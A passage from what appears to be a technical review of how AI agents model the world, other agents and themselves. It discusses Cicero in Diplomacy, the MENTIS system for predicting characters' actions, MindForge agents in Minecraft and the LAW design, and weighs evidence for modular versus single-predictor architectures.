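Here τ(a) is how often people would make move a, and Q(a) is what the move is worth to the player. Suppose people in an ally's position attack 20% of the time, and attacking would raise the ally's expected score by 0.1. With λ = 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%. With λ = 0.1 it is 40%, and with λ = 0.02 it is 97%. As λ gets smaller, the prediction moves from typical human play toward the move with the highest expected score.

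Cicero has no separate component for detecting lies. In one example, it plays France and proposes ending a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero puts the chance that England will retreat at 85% and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies with hostility, Cicero expects an attack and attacks first. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to abandon two territories, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them out would make it too vulnerable.

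Cicero predicts an enemy's moves using only its conversation with that enemy, so it doesn't assume that the enemy knows about a plan Cicero has made privately with an ally. This gives it some of the benefits of tracking beliefs, although it predicts actions and keeps no explicit record of what anyone believes.

In 40 anonymous games against 82 people, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues also had experts rate unfiltered messages in 126 situations. With the full system, 93% of messages fitted Cicero's plan and 37% were of notably high quality. Removing the intents lowered these figures to 83% and 29%, and also removing the state of the board lowered them to 76% and 21%. The intents improved the messages, but these ratings don't show how many games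 Cicero would have won without them.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed its human opponents but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, and the researchers conclude that it wins through strategy. This weakens the claim that Cicero is a good negotiator more than the claim that it models other players, since its strategy depends on predicting their moves. Cicero's design also limits its conversation, because it bases its messages on the moves it actually intends to make, and those moves can't represent asking a question or explaining a decision. It also doesn't consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

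Later Diplomacy agents have relied less on specialised parts and on games played by humans. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Richelieu learns by playing against itself, and DipLLM is a lightly fine-tuned language model. The paper also provides a test set-up in which any language model can play the full game, including the negotiations.

### Mental World Modeling

Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, start from a situation much like the one in the kitchen, where someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away. They divide the state into a physical part p and a mental part m, which includes beliefs, goals, emotions, relationships and social rules. An action also has a physical part aₚ and a mental part aₘ. If Ben hands Ana the mug, the movement is physical, while the meaning, perhaps an apology, is mental. The transition model then has two factors:

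- physical: P(p′ | p, m, aₚ)
- mental: P(m′ | p, m, aₚ, aₘ)

The physical result depends on m because Ana may refuse the mug. It doesn't depend directly on aₘ, because an apology can't move anything unless Ben expresses it through words or movements.

Their system, MENTIS, puts this into practice by prompting an existing language model, without further training. In one of their test stories, Amy wants to finish a painting, but Lisa has put a sports bag on the chair in front of Amy's desk. Lisa thinks Amy has finished for the day, and earlier that week she asked Amy not to move her things without permission. MENTIS has to choose Amy's next action from six options, and does so in five stages:

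1. It turns the story into a structured description of the physical and mental state, including Lisa's false belief and her rule about her things.
2. It works out what Amy can observe. The bag hides the drawing board, so its exact position has to be left out.
3. It splits each option into a physical and a mental part, such as speaking to Lisa and correcting her without blame.
4. It predicts the next physical and mental state for each option. The chair ends up clear whether Amy asks Lisa to move the bag or moves it herself, but moving it herself breaks Lisa's rule.
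5. It scores each predicted future for physical plausibility, for consistency with Amy's beliefs and goals, and for social appropriateness.

A fixed rule outside the language model then picks the option with the best combined score. The language model supplies all the knowledge about people and objects. Fei and Zhao specified the state format, the order of the stages and the decision rule by hand.

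They tested eight language models on 448 such stories: 320 in text, 100 with images and 28 as videos with sound. The scores below are close to the percentage of correct answers. People scored 98.5.

| Method | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 | 69.6 |
| Reasoning before answering | 74.6 | 79.2 |
| Majority vote over six rounds of reasoning | 77.9 | 83.6 |
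| Free-form notes on the state | 80.3 | 84.0 |
| Structured physical and mental state | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 | 90.7 |
| MENTIS without mental information | 75.8 | 80.1 |
| MENTIS without physical information | 71.4 | 78.0 |
| MENTIS with separate physical and mental predictions | 81.5 | 85.3 |

The results support a weaker claim than Fei and Zhao's conclusion that explicit mental modelling is necessary for predicting human decisions. Removing the mental information lowers the score by 12 points, but it also leaves MENTIS without facts that a model answering directly can still take from the story. The comparison with the majority vote is a better test of whether writing these facts down helps, and MENTIS scores 10 points higher than the vote. MENTIS also makes more predictions per story, but the extra computation may not explain its lead, since going from one round of reasoning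 to six added only 3.3 points.

How the correct answers were chosen is a bigger problem. The models have to pick the character's most likely action, but the annotators chose the answer they considered most defensible. The question about Amy is what she should do, and many people would move the bag instead. MENTIS scores options for social appropriateness, which suits a test of good judgement about fictional people, but the results may not carry over to predicting what real people do.

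To find the weakest stage, Fei and Zhao replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate results with the annotators' versions. The annotators' predictions of the next state raised the score by 3.5 points, their descriptions of the present state by 2.8, and their accounts of what the character observes by 1.7. Fei and Zhao therefore identify prediction as the main bottleneck. But the annotators' predictions also record the harm that a bad option would do, so some of the gain may come from hints about the right answer. Skipping the third stage and using the options as written raised the score by 0.7 points, or about three stories, so there is no evidence that splitting the actions helped.

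MENTIS looks only one step ahead and treats its guesses about people's minds as facts instead of assigning them probabilities. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) describes MMEA, a system that addresses the first limit. MMEA keeps a continuing model of one person and updates it as past experiences affect how that person interprets new events.

### MindForge

The agents in *MindForge* (Lică, Colle and colleagues, 2024) have to act for themselves, whereas MENTIS predicts a character from the outside. The MindForge agents extend Voyager, an earlier agent that plays Minecraft by having a language model write and run short programs. Each agent keeps written beliefs about what it perceives, its task, its conversations and its partner. Its record of the partner links what the partner has seen to what the partner believes, wants and does. When a message arrives, the agent updates this record, describes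 the situation from the partner's point of view and then replies.

In one case, a weak agent believed it needed an axe to collect wood. After talking with a stronger agent, it updated its stored belief: it could punch the tree with its bare hands.

An agent running on Mixtral-8x7B improved from 29% to 67% at collecting a block of dirt when it had help from an agent running on the much stronger GPT-4. When the agents talked without taking each other's perspective, the success rate was 54%. Lică and colleagues ran 24 trials of each version, so perspective-taking added about three successes. On two harder tasks, replacing the structured record of the partner with a simpler prompt reduced success by about one trial in 24. Without the memory of past failures, the Mixtral agent had one fewer success on each of two tasks, but an agent running on Llama 3.1-8B collected dirt slightly more often. The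 evidence that conversation with an expert helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular part of the design.

Modelling a partner helps little if neither agent knows the answer. When two equally weak agents worked together without an expert, success fell in four of six comparisons and improved in none, because they reinforced each other's mistakes. But after some guidance from GPT-4, pairs of Mixtral agents improved from 62% to 79% over seven rounds of conversation with each other.

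The agents also need to know when to ask for help. When Lică and colleagues let the weaker agents decide this for themselves, those running on Mistral-7B never asked, although they usually failed on their own. So an agent can have a record of its own beliefs and goals but no usable estimate of its abilities.

### An agent model on top of a world model

*Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023) proposes a more general design called LAW. An agent model contains a goal, a belief about the current state, a world model and a planner that uses the other three. A level-0 agent model uses these parts to choose its own actions. A level-1 agent model also contains level-0 models of other agents, much as in an interactive POMDP. The language model is the "backend", which can implement any of these parts but doesn't determine how they fit together.

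Hu and Shu presented the design without experiments. Their closest example was Reasoning-via-Planning, a method that prompts one language model both to propose reasoning steps and to predict the state after each step. A search program then compares different sequences of steps. They knew of little work that used a language model as a separate module for updating beliefs. Later systems for household tasks and false-belief stories have partly filled this gap, as has MENTIS.

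The table shows how each of these agents or designs covers the world, other agents and itself.

| System | The world | Other agents | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | hand-written game rules; learned values for positions | learned from human games and adjusted by a hand-written planner | its planned moves, but not its abilities |
| MENTIS | a language model fills in a hand-written format | a language model fills in a hand-written format | missing |
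| MindForge | written beliefs, but no explicit prediction of an action's result | a written record of each partner | written beliefs and goals, but no reliable estimate of its abilities |
| LAW | a language model, perhaps with a video model | a nested model of each agent | a goal and a belief about the world |

The self-model is the least developed part of every system in the table. None of these systems allows for the possibility that its goal is wrong, and none has a component for reporting its internal states.

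### Prediction, simulation and revision

Chu and colleagues distinguish three levels of world modelling. A predictor forecasts one step ahead. A simulator chains these forecasts to compare courses of action, and the forecasts must follow the rules of the domain. In social settings, those rules include people's beliefs, goals and norms. An evolver collects new evidence when its predictions keep failing, revises its model and checks the revision before relying on it. The levels describe what a system is doing at a given moment, so one agent can use all three.

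MENTIS is mostly a predictor by this standard, because the six futures it compares are each only one step long. Cicero also predicts other players mainly for the current turn, and uses a learned estimate of the resulting position's value. It changes its predictions after every message, but this is ordinary updating, since its networks and planning program stay the same. Reasoning-via-Planning is a simulator because it looks several steps ahead, though mainly in puzzles and mathematics, where there is nobody else to predict.

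MindForge comes closest to revising its model, as when its agent stopped believing that it needed an axe. But the agent usually depends on a partner to correct it, and it has no separate check that the new belief is better. MindForge also revises beliefs without being a simulator, so a system can reach part of the third level without reaching the second.

### Separate modules or one predictor

One view is that designers should keep the parts separate and give them explicit variables, as in MENTIS. The other is that a large enough predictor, trained on what agents see and do, will develop the parts by itself. Small transformers provide some evidence for the second view, since they form belief states that nobody built into them. However, the networks trained on taxi routes show that a predictor can do very well on ordinary tests and still have a poor map.

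In practice, the two views overlap. MENTIS uses one language model for parsing, observation and prediction, so its modules are largely different prompts to the same predictor. Too much separation also hurts performance, since MENTIS lost 6.4 points when its physical and mental predictions couldn't use each other's part of the state.

**Accuracy.** Modules help weak models. With Mistral-7B, Voyager collected dirt in 7% of trials, and fine-tuning on recordings of GPT-4 didn't improve this. With the same model, a MindForge agent working alone succeeded in 37.5%. Voyager with GPT-4 succeeded every time, without any model of a partner. A better language model therefore raised the success rate more than better modules did, at least on a task that requires little understanding of others.

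Strong models may still benefit from MENTIS's structure on social tasks. MENTIS's lead over majority voting fell from 11.7 points with GPT-4.1, the weakest model tested, to 7.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest. But the stronger model had less room to improve, and MENTIS closed nearly half of the remaining gap to human performance with both models, so these results don't suggest that better models will soon make the structure useless.

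A modular system can also fail because its designers left out a variable. Hu and Shu acknowledge that their design assumes people act on goals or rewards, although social norms can also drive behaviour. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) gives an explicitly incomplete list of things to represent, including emotions, long-term memory and beliefs about others' mental states. Liu and colleagues decline to recommend a single format because different applications need different variables. A single predictor doesn't need such a list, but it may fail to learn something that rarely helps it predict its training data.

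**Resources.** MENTIS needs no training, but for each decision it makes 12 predictions, one physical and one mental for each option, on top of its other stages. Cicero needed human games, several specialised networks and a set of filters that included 16 classifiers, and most of this would be useless outside Diplomacy. A single predictor takes more resources to train, but it can be used for many tasks and can answer in one pass. A compromise is to run the extra stages only when they are likely to help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, MENTIS scored 26 points higher than direct answers on stories about relationships between people, but only 14 points higher on stories about objects.

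Fei and Zhao oppose merging everything into one predictor, mainly because separate parts can be checked. If MENTIS gives a wrong answer about Amy, an engineer can see whether it missed Lisa's rule or scored the options badly. With a single network, researchers need experiments like those on the taxi networks to find out what went wrong.

Written variables can also mislead, because a language model may write down a belief and then not use it. Fei and Zhao propose testing future systems by editing a belief or a social rule and checking whether the predicted observations and outcomes change accordingly. Researchers could test a single predictor the same way by changing its activations, as they did with the Othello boards.
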